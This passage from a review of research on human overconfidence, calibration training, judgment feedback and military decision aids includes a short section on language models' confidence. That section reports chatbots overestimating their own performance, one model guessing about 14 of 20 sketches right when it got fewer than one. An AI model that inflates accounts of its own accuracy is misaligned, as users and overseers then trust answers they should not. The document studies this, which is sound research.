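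The training helped modestly with several related probability tasks but did not help with two others. Because people improved quickly, Koriat and colleagues inferred that they had learned a simple adjustment, such as saying 70 percent where they would once have said 80. Such an adjustment helps only if people make the same error on the next task.

About a third of the participants seemed well calibrated on some tasks before any training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who had recruited them through personal contacts, suspected that the group was unusual. When they later tested 71 people who had answered a newspaper advertisement, only six had calibration scores below 0.010, their cutoff for "pretty well calibrated".

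### Experts, trained people and novices on the same 500 questions

If a simple adjustment is enough to correct overconfidence, people who have only read about overconfidence should be able to make it. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested eight experts: six psychologists in the field, including themselves, and two research assistants. They compared the experts with 12 untrained people and 15 people who had finished the calibration training three months to a year earlier.

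Everyone answered the same 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people or which of two historical events came first. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff classed a question as easy when the two numbers being compared, such as the cities' populations, were far apart. They measured sensitivity to difficulty by dividing the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in the share of right answers, so the ideal value is 1.0.

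| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Calibration score (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with certainty | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Right when certain | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The untrained people were overconfident by about six points. The experts had overcorrected, and all were underconfident, by seven points on average, so their calibration score was hardly better than that of the untrained people. Five of the experts said they were purely guessing on 19 percent of the easy questions, but they got 65 percent of those right.

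Perceptronics concluded in 1983 that the experts had made only a technical correction, because they had lowered their confidence but their curves were still as flat as those of untrained people. On that reading, they were no better at telling which of their answers were right. The 1980 figures only partly support this. The experts' confidence followed difficulty more closely than either other group's, though it changed only 60 percent as much as it should have. Nobody had tested these experts before they took up the subject, so the comparison can't show whether reading the research made them more sensitive to difficulty.

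The trained group may also have scored well simply because the test happened to be the right difficulty for them. People are best calibrated at the difficulty where their overconfidence on hard questions turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that this happened at about 78 percent correct for the untrained people and 63 percent for the trained. The trained group got 67 percent right, close to their estimated best point.

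### Fischhoff's remedies

Fischhoff sorted possible cures for overconfidence by what each assumes is at fault. The task may be unfair or confusing, the person may lack a skill, or the way the question is asked may not draw out what the person knows. His table, which Perceptronics reprinted, also covers cases where the person's judgment can't be improved. An organization can then replace the person, correct the stated probabilities by formula, or plan for errors. The table in this section gives the results for remedies that researchers had tested by 1983.

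| Assumed fault | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Raise the stakes | No improvement |
| Task | Clarify the instructions | No improvement |
| Task | Sort questions by how much one knows before giving probabilities | No improvement |
| Person | Warn against overconfidence | No improvement |
| Person | Intensive training with personal feedback | Improvement, with limited transfer |
| Fit between them | List reasons why the answer may be wrong | Improvement in most tests |
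| Fit between them | Show a second possible answer | Less overconfidence, but some remained |

To test the effect of instructions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave about half of their 71 participants three pages that explained calibration, compared a well-calibrated person to an accurate thermometer, and went through the tables for Paul and Baruch. These participants did no better than those who got the usual short instructions. Both groups were overconfident by about ten points, so people evidently misjudged what they knew even though they understood the scale.

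Koriat and colleagues thought people were overconfident because, after settling on an answer, they search their memories for evidence that supports it and neglect evidence against it. In the first experiment, participants answered ten questions normally and then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each possible answer. Although they received no feedback, their overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, and their share of right answers rose from 63 to 67 percent.

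A second experiment tested reasons for and against the chosen answer separately. Writing one reason in favor changed almost nothing, as one would expect if people already do this unprompted. Writing one reason against improved the calibration score from 0.015 to 0.009, but overconfidence fell by only two points, a change that chance could explain. Writing one reason of each kind did not reliably improve results. Koriat and colleagues also had to drop 11 of the 66 people assigned to write contrary reasons because they wrote mostly supporting ones. In a later Navy-funded test by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein, giving reasons on both sides did not improve performance. The full exercise took about three minutes per question, which would be hard to fit into a job with hundreds of alarms a day.

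Lichtenstein herself came to doubt calibration training, and in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They concluded that a perfectly consistent reasoner who learns each outcome before making the next judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the reasoner should expect to be calibrated for a set of similar events only if the events are independent of one another. Suppose an officer judges 50 aircraft and every judgment depends on the same report about enemy tactics. If the report is false, all 50 judgments may be wrong, even if 80 percent was a reasonable probability for each. Kadane and Lichtenstein thought, though, that the finding of widespread overconfidence was probably still valid.

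### Did the choice of questions create the effect?

In the 1990s the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin argued that much of the overconfidence came from how experimenters chose their questions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives the example of a person who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger and relies on a clue, such as that only one of them has a team in the top soccer league. If that clue picks the larger city in 80 percent of such pairs, then 80 percent confidence is justified. But quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, and the clue fails more often on those.

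Gigerenzer and colleagues asked participants about randomly drawn pairs of large West German cities. Participants got 72 percent of these questions right, with an average confidence of 71 percent. On general-knowledge questions chosen in the usual way, they got 53 percent right with an average confidence of 67 percent. Juslin reported a similar contrast in 1994 with questions about countries.

The Oregon researchers had warned about misleading questions in 1976, and they asked the secretaries who picked items for the 500-question test to avoid such questions. Some got in anyway. In the pool that Koriat and colleagues used, only 32 percent of people had answered the hardest question correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

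Other researchers replied that choosing questions at random does not always remove overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, drew pairs of American states at random and still found overconfidence. It was greatest when people judged which state had the higher high-school graduation rate, where they did little better than guess. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, found only slight overconfidence with randomly chosen two-option questions but much more when people gave ranges. The choice of questions also can't explain the benefit of listing contrary reasons, because Koriat and colleagues used the same pool of questions with and without the exercise.

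Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed many earlier data sets and found that average overconfidence on two-option questions was close to zero when experimenters had sampled the questions at random. They also argued that much of the tendency for overconfidence to rise with difficulty is a statistical effect, a possibility that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had raised in 1980. Because a person's confidence is an imperfect guide to how hard a question is, average confidence on a set of questions picked for being hard will fall less than accuracy does, even if the person has no general tendency to overrate their knowledge.

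The 80 and 65 percent figures therefore describe people answering fairly hard questions that someone else selected, not a constant of human judgment. But some supervisors work under those conditions. An operator who judges only the hard cases, as in Chinnis and colleagues' screening arrangement, has good reason to expect overconfidence, whatever its cause.

### Forecasters and intelligence analysts

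The largest test of calibration on real events came from a forecasting tournament funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed nearly 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. Overall, the forecasters were overconfident by only 3 points. As events approached and news came in, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

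Some forecasters got about an hour of training. They were taught to check how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and beware of both overconfidence and excessive caution. The training halved overconfidence over the following year, and trained forecasters who also worked in teams were overconfident by 1 point. The effect lasted far longer than the Oregon training would lead one to expect. But these volunteers made many forecasts on real questions and learned the outcomes, as weather forecasters do. Intelligence analysts rarely get such prompt feedback.

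In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes repeated tests, personal feedback, and exercises such as assuming that one's answer is wrong and explaining why. Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about the populations of large cities. They also estimated 20 other populations, giving ranges that they were meant to be 90 percent sure contained the true figures.

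On the ranges, the analysts started out overconfident and improved a great deal, so testing only the ranges would have made the course look like a clear success. On the true-or-false statements, they started out underconfident, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and had not taught them to judge their own knowledge better.

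The study had no untrained comparison group, and on the true-or-false task it compared each analyst's average confidence with overall accuracy. Baruch would get a perfect mark on that measure, so the measure could have missed an improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. Still, the study's conclusion fits the experts of 1980, who also ended up underconfident. An analyst who becomes too cautious about everything gives a commander less to act on, and a supervisor who becomes too cautious will defer to a machine in cases where the supervisor was right.

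Short, inexpensive training has given mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students forecast college football games and found that less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) tested feedback designed for large-scale use and found no improvement in experiments with 610 and 871 people. The kind of feedback may matter, since Stone and Opel (2000) found that different kinds improve different skills.

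### Confidence reports by language models

A person who checks a language model's answers has to judge the model's confidence as well as their own. Researchers can ask a model how sure it is and score its replies the same way they score a person's. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and several chatbots predict their scores on tasks such as trivia and recognizing hand-drawn sketches, then estimate afterwards how well they had done. Both were generally overconfident beforehand. People tended to lower their estimates after doing the task, but the chatbots often did not. Google's Gemini recognized fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but its average estimate afterwards was about 14.

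One cause of such overconfidence is training that rewards a model only for right answers. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability with each answer and subtracted its Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

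Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated probability. A wrong answer scores −1 if given with certainty and −0.01 if given with 10 percent confidence. Training with this score cut the models' calibration error by as much as 90 percent without making them less accurate. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions that were not in the training, whereas the Oregon training achieved this only partly with people.

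Better calibration inside a model does not help readers who never see the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated the answers' accuracy and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling which answers were right.

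## Experiments on which feedback improves judgment

The calibration training that worked in Oregon gave people detailed reports on their past judgments. A simpler method would be to tell people how each case turned out and let them learn from experience. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s with tasks in which a person predicts an outcome from several unreliable cues. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on such tasks. Berndt Brehmer, one of the field's most active researchers, argued in 1980 that nobody had shown that experience improves judgment.

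### How the lens model scores a judge

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1940s to study perception, helps explain how people can have a lot of experience and learn little from it. A judge can't see the outcome directly and has to look at it through a "lens" of imperfect cues. An officer, for example, might rate how dangerous an approaching aircraft is from how steadily it is descending and how long it has kept radio silence. Researchers describe such a judge with two equations, one that predicts the true danger from the cues and one that predicts the officer's ratings from the same cues. They then calculate three correlations. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.)

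- Predictability (*R*ₑ) is the correlation between the true danger and the predictions of the danger equation.
- Consistency (*R*ₛ) is the correlation between the officer's ratings and the predictions of the ratings equation. It is low if the officer rates similar aircraft differently from day to day.
- Knowledge (*G*) is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high if the officer gives the cues roughly the right weights.

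Achievement (*r*ₐ) is the correlation between the officer's ratings and the true danger. Durbin (1991), in *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*, gives the formula that connects all four:

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₛ × *R*ₑ

A fuller version adds a term for anything the officer notices that linear equations do not capture, such as two cues that are informative only in combination.

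Suppose descent should count three times as much as silence, but the officer counts silence three times as much as descent. If the two cues are unrelated and measured on the same scale, the officer's knowledge is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/(3² + 1²), or 0.6. The table shows what the officer would gain from fixing each fault.

| Officer | Knowledge | Consistency | Predictability | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
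| Wrong weights, some inconsistency | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Wrong weights, perfect consistency | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Right weights, some inconsistency | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Right weights, perfect consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Even a person or computer that applied the best equation every time would score only 0.8, because the cues don't fully predict the outcome.

### Why outcomes can teach the wrong lesson

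With a predictability of 0.8, the cues account for 64 percent of the variation in danger (0.8²), and things the officer can't see account for the rest. Sooner or later an aircraft will show every sign of an attack and turn out to be an airliner. An officer who rated it dangerous judged the evidence correctly, but the outcome makes the rating look like a mistake. If the officer then gives descent less weight, his or her knowledge gets worse. An officer who changes the rule after every surprise also becomes less consistent.

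Trying to guess the exceptions to an imperfect warning sign makes predictions less accurate. If the sign precedes an attack 80 percent of the time, an officer who predicts an attack whenever it appears will be right 80 percent of the time. An officer who tries to guess the exceptions, by predicting an attack only 80 percent of the time the sign appears, will be right just 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). High school students made a similar mistake in a 1981 experiment that Holzworth summarizes. They tried complicated rules to account for random variation, although a straight line was the best rule.

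In 1973, Kenneth Hammond, who led much of the American research from the University of Colorado, tested outcome feedback with Summers and Deane. Some of their 30 undergraduates learned the right answer after every prediction, some received information about the task, and some received both. According to Holzworth, the students did not need outcome feedback to improve, and it hindered them. The experiment was small. An earlier one by Todd and Hammond, with 72 students, had found that adding right answers to information about the cues did not help.

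People can still learn from outcome feedback. In another experiment from Hammond's group, 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues and learned the result each time. They ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials. When the experimenters reversed the ranking halfway through, the nurses needed 40 to 60 trials to learn the new one. Joshua Klayman found in 1988 that students also used outcome feedback to discover cues that nobody had pointed out to them, especially if they could design their own tests.

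*The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties* (Adelman, 1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback in a study of 60 students. When the task description gave no hint of how the cues worked, students did better with cognitive feedback, even if the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. When the description correctly suggested how the cues worked, outcome feedback was just as good. An officer who already knows that a steady descent is a bad sign can use outcomes to refine that knowledge, but someone facing unfamiliar cues has to work out the rule from scratch.

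### The part of cognitive feedback that helps

In a 1989 review, William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into task information (how the cues relate to the outcome), cognitive information (how the person weighs the cues) and functional validity information (how well the person's judgments match the outcome). They concluded that cognitive feedback improves judgment and that task information is responsible for the improvement.

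Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues tested this conclusion in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information?* (1992). They had 133 students predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later the students received one of four combinations of feedback, or none, and made the predictions again. Every group that received task information did better than the group with no feedback. Students who learned only how they had weighted the evidence did no better than the no-feedback group, and adding this information to task information did not improve predictions further.

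Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 students and got the same result. They also varied the format of the feedback (numbers or graphs) and the amount of elaboration, but neither made much difference.

The lens model can explain this result. Someone who learns the right weights can use them at once, while someone who learns only that they have been giving silence three times as much weight as descent doesn't know whether that is a mistake. But the baseball task had known answers and a fixed rule, and an organization often can't supply task information because nobody knows the right weights.

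A much larger experiment, *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), found that none of these kinds of feedback systematically raised the share of correct predictions. It had 972 students predict whether an arrow would point left or right from the shape of a figure and the direction of the bars that formed it. All the students saw the right answer after each of 300 trials. Some also got regular messages about how useful each cue was, how much they relied on it, both, or their percentage of right answers.

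Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, tried to explain why extra feedback often fails in tasks with a few categories but helps in tasks with numbers. Their three experiments showed that extra feedback can work with categories if it helps people infer which way each cue points. A student who is told that shape has a weight of 0.6, for instance, still doesn't know whether a triangle means left or right. Task information therefore has to be in a form people can use to make a decision.

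Evidence from experienced professionals is more limited. Holzworth describes a 1990 trial in which 11 physicians estimated the probability that simulated patients with sore throats had a positive culture. After three sessions of computer feedback over six months, their estimates were better calibrated and closer to those of a statistical model. But *On the effectiveness of cognitive feedback from an interface agent* reports that task information made no difference to ten experts diagnosing problems with industrial machinery. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large effect.

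### A test on Navy intelligence analysts

Krotow (1992), a Navy lieutenant, tested cognitive feedback on 24 active-duty officers and enlisted personnel for her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Impact of Cognitive Feedback on the Performance of Intelligence Analysts*. The participants worked, or had worked, in intelligence or code-related jobs and averaged 5.5 years of experience as analysts.

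The analysts had to locate a ship suspected of smuggling cocaine through the Caribbean. Each set of messages gave the ship's type and speed, the hours since the last contact, the weather, and the distance to a Cuban naval exercise. The analyst then named one of 36 squares on a chart. The program that set the true position weighted the ship, the last contact and the weather equally, and added a random error. The Cuban exercise had almost no effect. Analysts worked through the messages in blocks of 40.

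Krotow randomly assigned 12 analysts to each of two groups. Analysts in the first group could ask only for the ship's true positions, and could not change their answers after seeing them. Analysts in the second group could also call up bar charts of the weights they were using and the true weights, and a list of the positions they would have chosen if they had applied their own rule consistently. They could revise their answers as often as they liked before asking for the true positions.

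| Feedback available | Achievement | Consistency | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.658 | 0.811 | 0.717 |
| Cognitive and outcome | 0.841 | 0.914 | 0.967 |

The group with cognitive feedback did better on every measure. Its biggest advantage was in knowledge, as expected, since its members could look up the true weights.

In her thesis, Krotow reported that the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance, but the figures in her statistical table imply a model with about 60 terms rather than a simple comparison of two groups. If the standard deviations she printed describe the 12 analysts in each group, a difference in achievement this large would arise by chance about one time in 100, so the direction of the result is probably sound. Under the simple lens formula, the outcome-only group's knowledge and consistency would give an achievement of at most about 0.6, even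 in a perfectly predictable task, but its reported achievement is higher. Either these analysts noticed something that the straight-line equations missed, or one of the figures is wrong.

The experiment's design limits the result more than the statistics do. Analysts with cognitive feedback could correct their answers while looking at the true weights, so the experiment shows that the display helped them during the task, but not that they learned anything they could use without it. Krotow also did not report how well the aid would have done alone. A program that knows the true weights can apply them itself, and by the lens formula it would do at least as well as any analyst. In real intelligence work, though, nobody knows the true weights, and they may change when an opponent changes tactics.

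Durbin, whose thesis had the same supervisor, found that students given cognitive feedback also improved in achievement, consistency and knowledge when some of their information was irrelevant.

### Accuracy and confidence need different feedback

The Balzer experiments measured how well people predicted outcomes. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) also measured whether people knew how good their predictions were. Stone and Opel showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides before training and 100 afterwards, half of them hard and half easy.

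One group received graphs of their own calibration and a few minutes of personal advice. Another group attended a half-hour art history lesson, and a control group had no training. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points.

| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Right answers, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Right answers, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 19 → 11 | 56% → 58% | 4 → −2 | 73% → 75% |
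| Art history lesson | 18 → 18 | 57% → 71% | 4 → 11 | 74% → 81% |
| None | 19 → 17 | 58% → 60% | 5 → 2 | 75% → 79% |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not make students better at telling the periods apart. They mostly learned to avoid saying 0 or 100 percent. The lesson clearly improved their ability to tell the periods apart on the hard slides. On the easy slides, it raised the share of right answers by about 7 percentage points but average confidence by about 14, from 78 to 92 percent. The increase in overconfidence was statistically significant only on the easy slides. Stone and Opel suggested that the lesson presented each period's features as firm rules, so students thought they had learned more than they had.

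On the hard slides, the people who took the lesson still had the best Brier scores of the three groups. On the easy slides, their extra overconfidence canceled the benefit, and they scored about the same as the untrained group (0.152 and 0.153). A course that teaches reviewers about a subject could therefore make them more accurate but also more overconfident. Stone and Opel recommended giving both kinds of feedback.

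Feedback can also make people worse at a task. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from research on many kinds of performance. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative explained the failures. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well as it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. The Balzer results fit this theory, since information about the task helped and information about the person did not. The calibration graphs are harder to reconcile with it, because they were entirely about the person yet reduced overconfidence.

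### Feedback about an aid and about one's own reliance

A person who supervises an aid has to judge the aid as well as the case. Seong and Bisantz, in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), therefore used the lens model to give people feedback about the aid. Participants identified aircraft with the help of aids of varying quality. Those who also received this feedback performed significantly better and could compensate for a poor aid, and their trust matched the aid's quality more closely. Because the aid is part of a supervisor's task, these results extend Balzer and colleagues' findings on task information. They also agree with Lehner and Zirk's earlier result for expert systems.

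A different kind of feedback would show people how they rely on the aid, such as what share of its correct labels an officer accepts and what share of its incorrect ones. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to give AI overseers or raters a record like this and test whether they improve.

Some recent studies measure people's reliance on AI without telling them the results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studies people who check facts with an AI assistant, a task meant to resemble overseeing more capable systems. It measures how much the raters overrely and underrely on the assistant, but uses the results to compare ways of displaying its advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, gave participants no explicit feedback. It lists feedback about the AI's accuracy and about people's own initial judgments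 as a subject for future experiments.

Other researchers use outcome feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watch colored dots for a second, see an AI's guess about the most common color and its stated confidence, and decide whether the AI is right. They learn immediately whether they were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in its first experiment that people who got explicit feedback could adjust their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few interactions. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in everyday use because people mostly ask about things they don't know, the results of financial or career advice arrive late, and some historical and political questions are never settled.

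The success of outcome feedback here is consistent with Hammond's results. A run of outcomes is good evidence of how often an AI is right, because that is a single number to estimate. Learning which kinds of case it gets wrong is more like learning to predict from several unfamiliar cues, which people often do poorly when outcomes are their only feedback.

Even good feedback may not change what people do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three failures: people's stated beliefs about the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change while their reliance stays the same. It suggests testing running summaries of performance, which would be closer to the feedback that worked in Oregon. Asking people to reflect without giving them data seems to do little. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who reflected on their own confidence did not become much better at following the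 AI only when it was right.

The older experiments suggest that feedback on reliance, like the calibration graphs, would probably change how readily people accept advice without making them better at spotting errors. That could still be valuable with a very good aid, since even a user who can tell right advice from wrong can lower the aid's score by rejecting too much of its advice. Information about where the aid fails should help more when the aid is weaker or the reviewer can hardly tell right advice from wrong.

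Such feedback would have to report right and wrong advice separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that a user's rate of agreement with an AI does not show whether the user was right to agree. Measuring separate rates takes many cases when errors are rare. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time, 100 cases will contain about five errors. A reviewer who accepts three of those five has an observed overreliance rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. With 1,000 cases and 30 of 50 errors accepted, the range narrows to about 45 to 74 percent. Someone must also determine the right answer in every case, unless trainers plant the errors themselves.

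## Trials of decision aids with officers and intelligence analysts

Experimenters cannot count how often people ignore good advice unless they know which advice was good, and the researchers who tested military decision aids in the 1960s and 1970s often did not know. Some used laboratory tasks with answers they could calculate, and others asked senior officers for the best decision. In some trials, researchers scored decisions using the aid's own model.

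### Combining reports by Bayes' theorem

In probabilistic information processing, people judge reports one at a time and a computer combines their judgments. Suppose an analyst puts the odds of an attack across a border at 1 to 4, or 20 percent. A report arrives that the neighboring army has canceled all leave, and the analyst judges this three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. A second report says that field hospitals have moved to the border, and the analyst gives it a ratio of four. The computer multiplies:

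1/4 × 3 × 4 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. The analyst never has to estimate that probability, a task on which people in the poker-chip experiments were too cautious.

Multiplying by the second report's full ratio is valid only if that ratio stays the same once the analyst has seen the first report. If the army usually moves its hospitals when it cancels leave, even for an exercise, the second report's ratio might be only 1.5. The odds would then be 1.125 to 1, a probability of 53 percent.

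Most early tests favored the method. Fischer and colleagues describe a 1966 simulation in which Kaplan and Newman had people infer the target of a bombing raid from where the bombs fell. The computer generally gave the true target a probability 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people did unaided. In a larger simulation two years later, people read invented intelligence reports about nations in an imaginary future. People and the computer generally favored the same hypothesis, and the computer gave it much higher odds, but the simulation had no true answer, so nobody could tell whose odds were better. *Empirical Evaluation of a Decision-Analytic Aid* (Christen and Samet, 1980) reviews such work and cites a 1967 estimate that automatic combination would improve diagnostic decisions by 10 to 15 percent.

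Overlapping evidence was a serious problem. When Domas and Peterson tested it in 1972, the computer's probabilities were too extreme, and unaided judgment did better. Asking people to allow for the overlap in their ratios did not solve this. Schum, Southard and Wombolt had people sort related reports into bundles and judge each bundle as a whole, which worked no better than intuition with six reports but much better with more. However, the experimenters had told participants where to look for overlap, and a working analyst might not notice that today's report repeats one from two months ago.

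Fischer and colleagues thought the clearest evidence for decision analysis came from a program called JUDGE. Miller, Kaplan and Edwards asked Air Force pilots and officer cadets to divide a limited number of fighter strikes among requests that arrived over time. Participants either decided how many aircraft to send to each target or only said how much each target was worth and let the program allocate the aircraft. People making the allocations themselves achieved 40 to 50 percent of what a planner with perfect foresight could have, while the program achieved 85 to 90 percent. But the program's users had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment could not show how officers would treat its advice.

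### Two Navy evaluations

Developers usually tested whether people liked an aid. When Peterson and colleagues tested their Execution Aid with naval personnel, they used a questionnaire about its acceptability. They had considered a fuller set of criteria but dropped it, partly because they found no benchmark for performance.

ONR also wanted independent tests, so it hired Applied Psychological Services, a Pennsylvania company that had not built any of the aids. In *Evaluations of Operational Decision Aids. 1. The Strike Timing Aid*, Siegel and Madden (1980) tested a program for choosing when to launch an air strike from a carrier. The program took in forecasts of weather, available aircraft and enemy defenses, predicted each side's losses for each launch time, and combined these into a single expected value.

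Thirty people with naval flight experience and 30 midshipmen each ranked possible launch times for eight problems. Siegel and Madden compared their rankings with the aid's and with those of a panel of four naval officers. Scores in the table range from 0 for perfect agreement to 16 for a completely reversed ranking.

| Information available | Distance from the aid's ranking | Distance from the panel's ranking |
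|---|---|---|
| Full aid | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Forecasts and expected value | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Forecasts and predicted losses | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Full aid without ranges of uncertainty | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Forecasts only (no aid) | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Every version of the aid helped a great deal when measured by the aid's own standard, though Siegel and Madden acknowledged that this amounted to "assessing the aid against its own output". When measured by the panel's standard, the benefit was small and the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant.

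Their best-known result is that the aid increased the validity of decisions fivefold. They measured validity by correlating participants' first choices with the panel's, but they expressed each choice as the expected value the aid assigned to it, so even this comparison depended partly on the aid's model.

| Problems included | With full aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.39 | 0.27 |
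| Six, leaving out two where the panel struck early | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The factor of five comes from squaring the averages, which gives the share of variation explained as 50 percent with the aid and 9 percent without it. But the averaging counts six problems twice. Counting each of the eight problems once gives about 15 and 7 percent, so the aid only doubled validity.

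In the two omitted problems, the panel saw parked enemy aircraft and intelligence of an imminent attack, and chose to strike first despite the extra losses. The aid's model could not represent that reason for striking first. Omitting the problems makes sense when testing how well the aid does its intended job, but they would be the most valuable cases in a test of supervision because they show whether users notice what the aid has missed.

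Siegel and Madden also checked which information best predicted people's choices. Users typically picked one or two items that mattered to them and ignored the rest. The best predictor was the weather at the target, an input to the aid rather than one of its conclusions. On hard problems, users paid more attention to the predicted losses of their own aircraft and to the expected value. Most of the experienced participants said they would use such an aid in a real operation, at least as a supplement to other information.

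In the second evaluation, *Evaluations of Operational Decision Aids. 2. The Emissions Control Aid* (1980), Madden and Siegel asked military members of the US Naval Academy faculty to decide which radars a task force should leave on. An active radar can detect an attack, but it also helps an enemy find and identify the ship that carries it. The aid scored plans for surveillance and concealment, and users could revise a plan after seeing its scores.

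Plans made with the aid left about 25 percent more of the task force's value intact after a simulated air strike. Special training in emission control made no significant difference. Madden and Siegel called the surviving value an "internal criterion measure", so this score too may have depended on the aid's model. The aid proposed no plans of its own, so users had no advice to accept or reject, and there was no simple way to compare their plans with the aid's work alone.

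### When naval analysts overruled their aid

Christen and Samet of Perceptronics ran a stricter test, funded by DARPA and ONR. Their 24 participants were naval reserve officers who averaged almost ten years' experience in intelligence. Twelve used a decision aid built by Decisions and Designs, and the other twelve worked without it.

Each officer worked through two crises, one in Yugoslavia after its leader, Tito, died, and one in an invented country called Shamba. An attack was coming in one of them. After each of five intelligence summaries, the officer recommended one of four alert levels. Christen and Samet had written the summaries to point increasingly toward the truth, and other intelligence officers had checked that they did.

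Before the first summary, officers with the aid estimated the probability of an attack and rated how much they would regret each alert level if an attack came and if it did not. After each summary, they judged how likely its events would be if an attack were coming and if it were not. The computer updated the probability of attack and recommended the alert level with the best expected value.

Christen and Samet counted only the highest alert as correct before an attack and only "no alert" as correct when no attack followed. Their table of the officers' choices gives results under both this standard and a looser one that also accepts the next closest level.

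| Standard | Situation | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact level only | Attack coming | 67% | 20% |
| Exact level only | No attack | 10% | 40% |
| Exact or next level | Attack coming | 85% | 67% |
| Exact or next level | No attack | 47% | 92% |

Under the strict standard, the aid greatly improved decisions before an attack. When no attack was coming, the aided officers seemed to do worse, though that difference could be due to chance. Averaged over both situations, the aided officers were right 38 percent of the time and the unaided officers 30 percent, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Under the looser standard, the aided officers averaged 66 percent and the unaided officers 80 percent.

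The aid mainly made officers more willing to order a high alert. They had said they would regret being caught unprepared far more than preparing for an attack that never came, and the aid applied those values consistently. With the aided group's average ratings, the highest alert becomes the best choice once the probability of attack passes about 35 percent, and "no alert" is best only when that probability is below 1 percent. Christen and Samet scored "no alert" as the only right answer in peaceful cases, which penalized the aid for applying the officers' own values.

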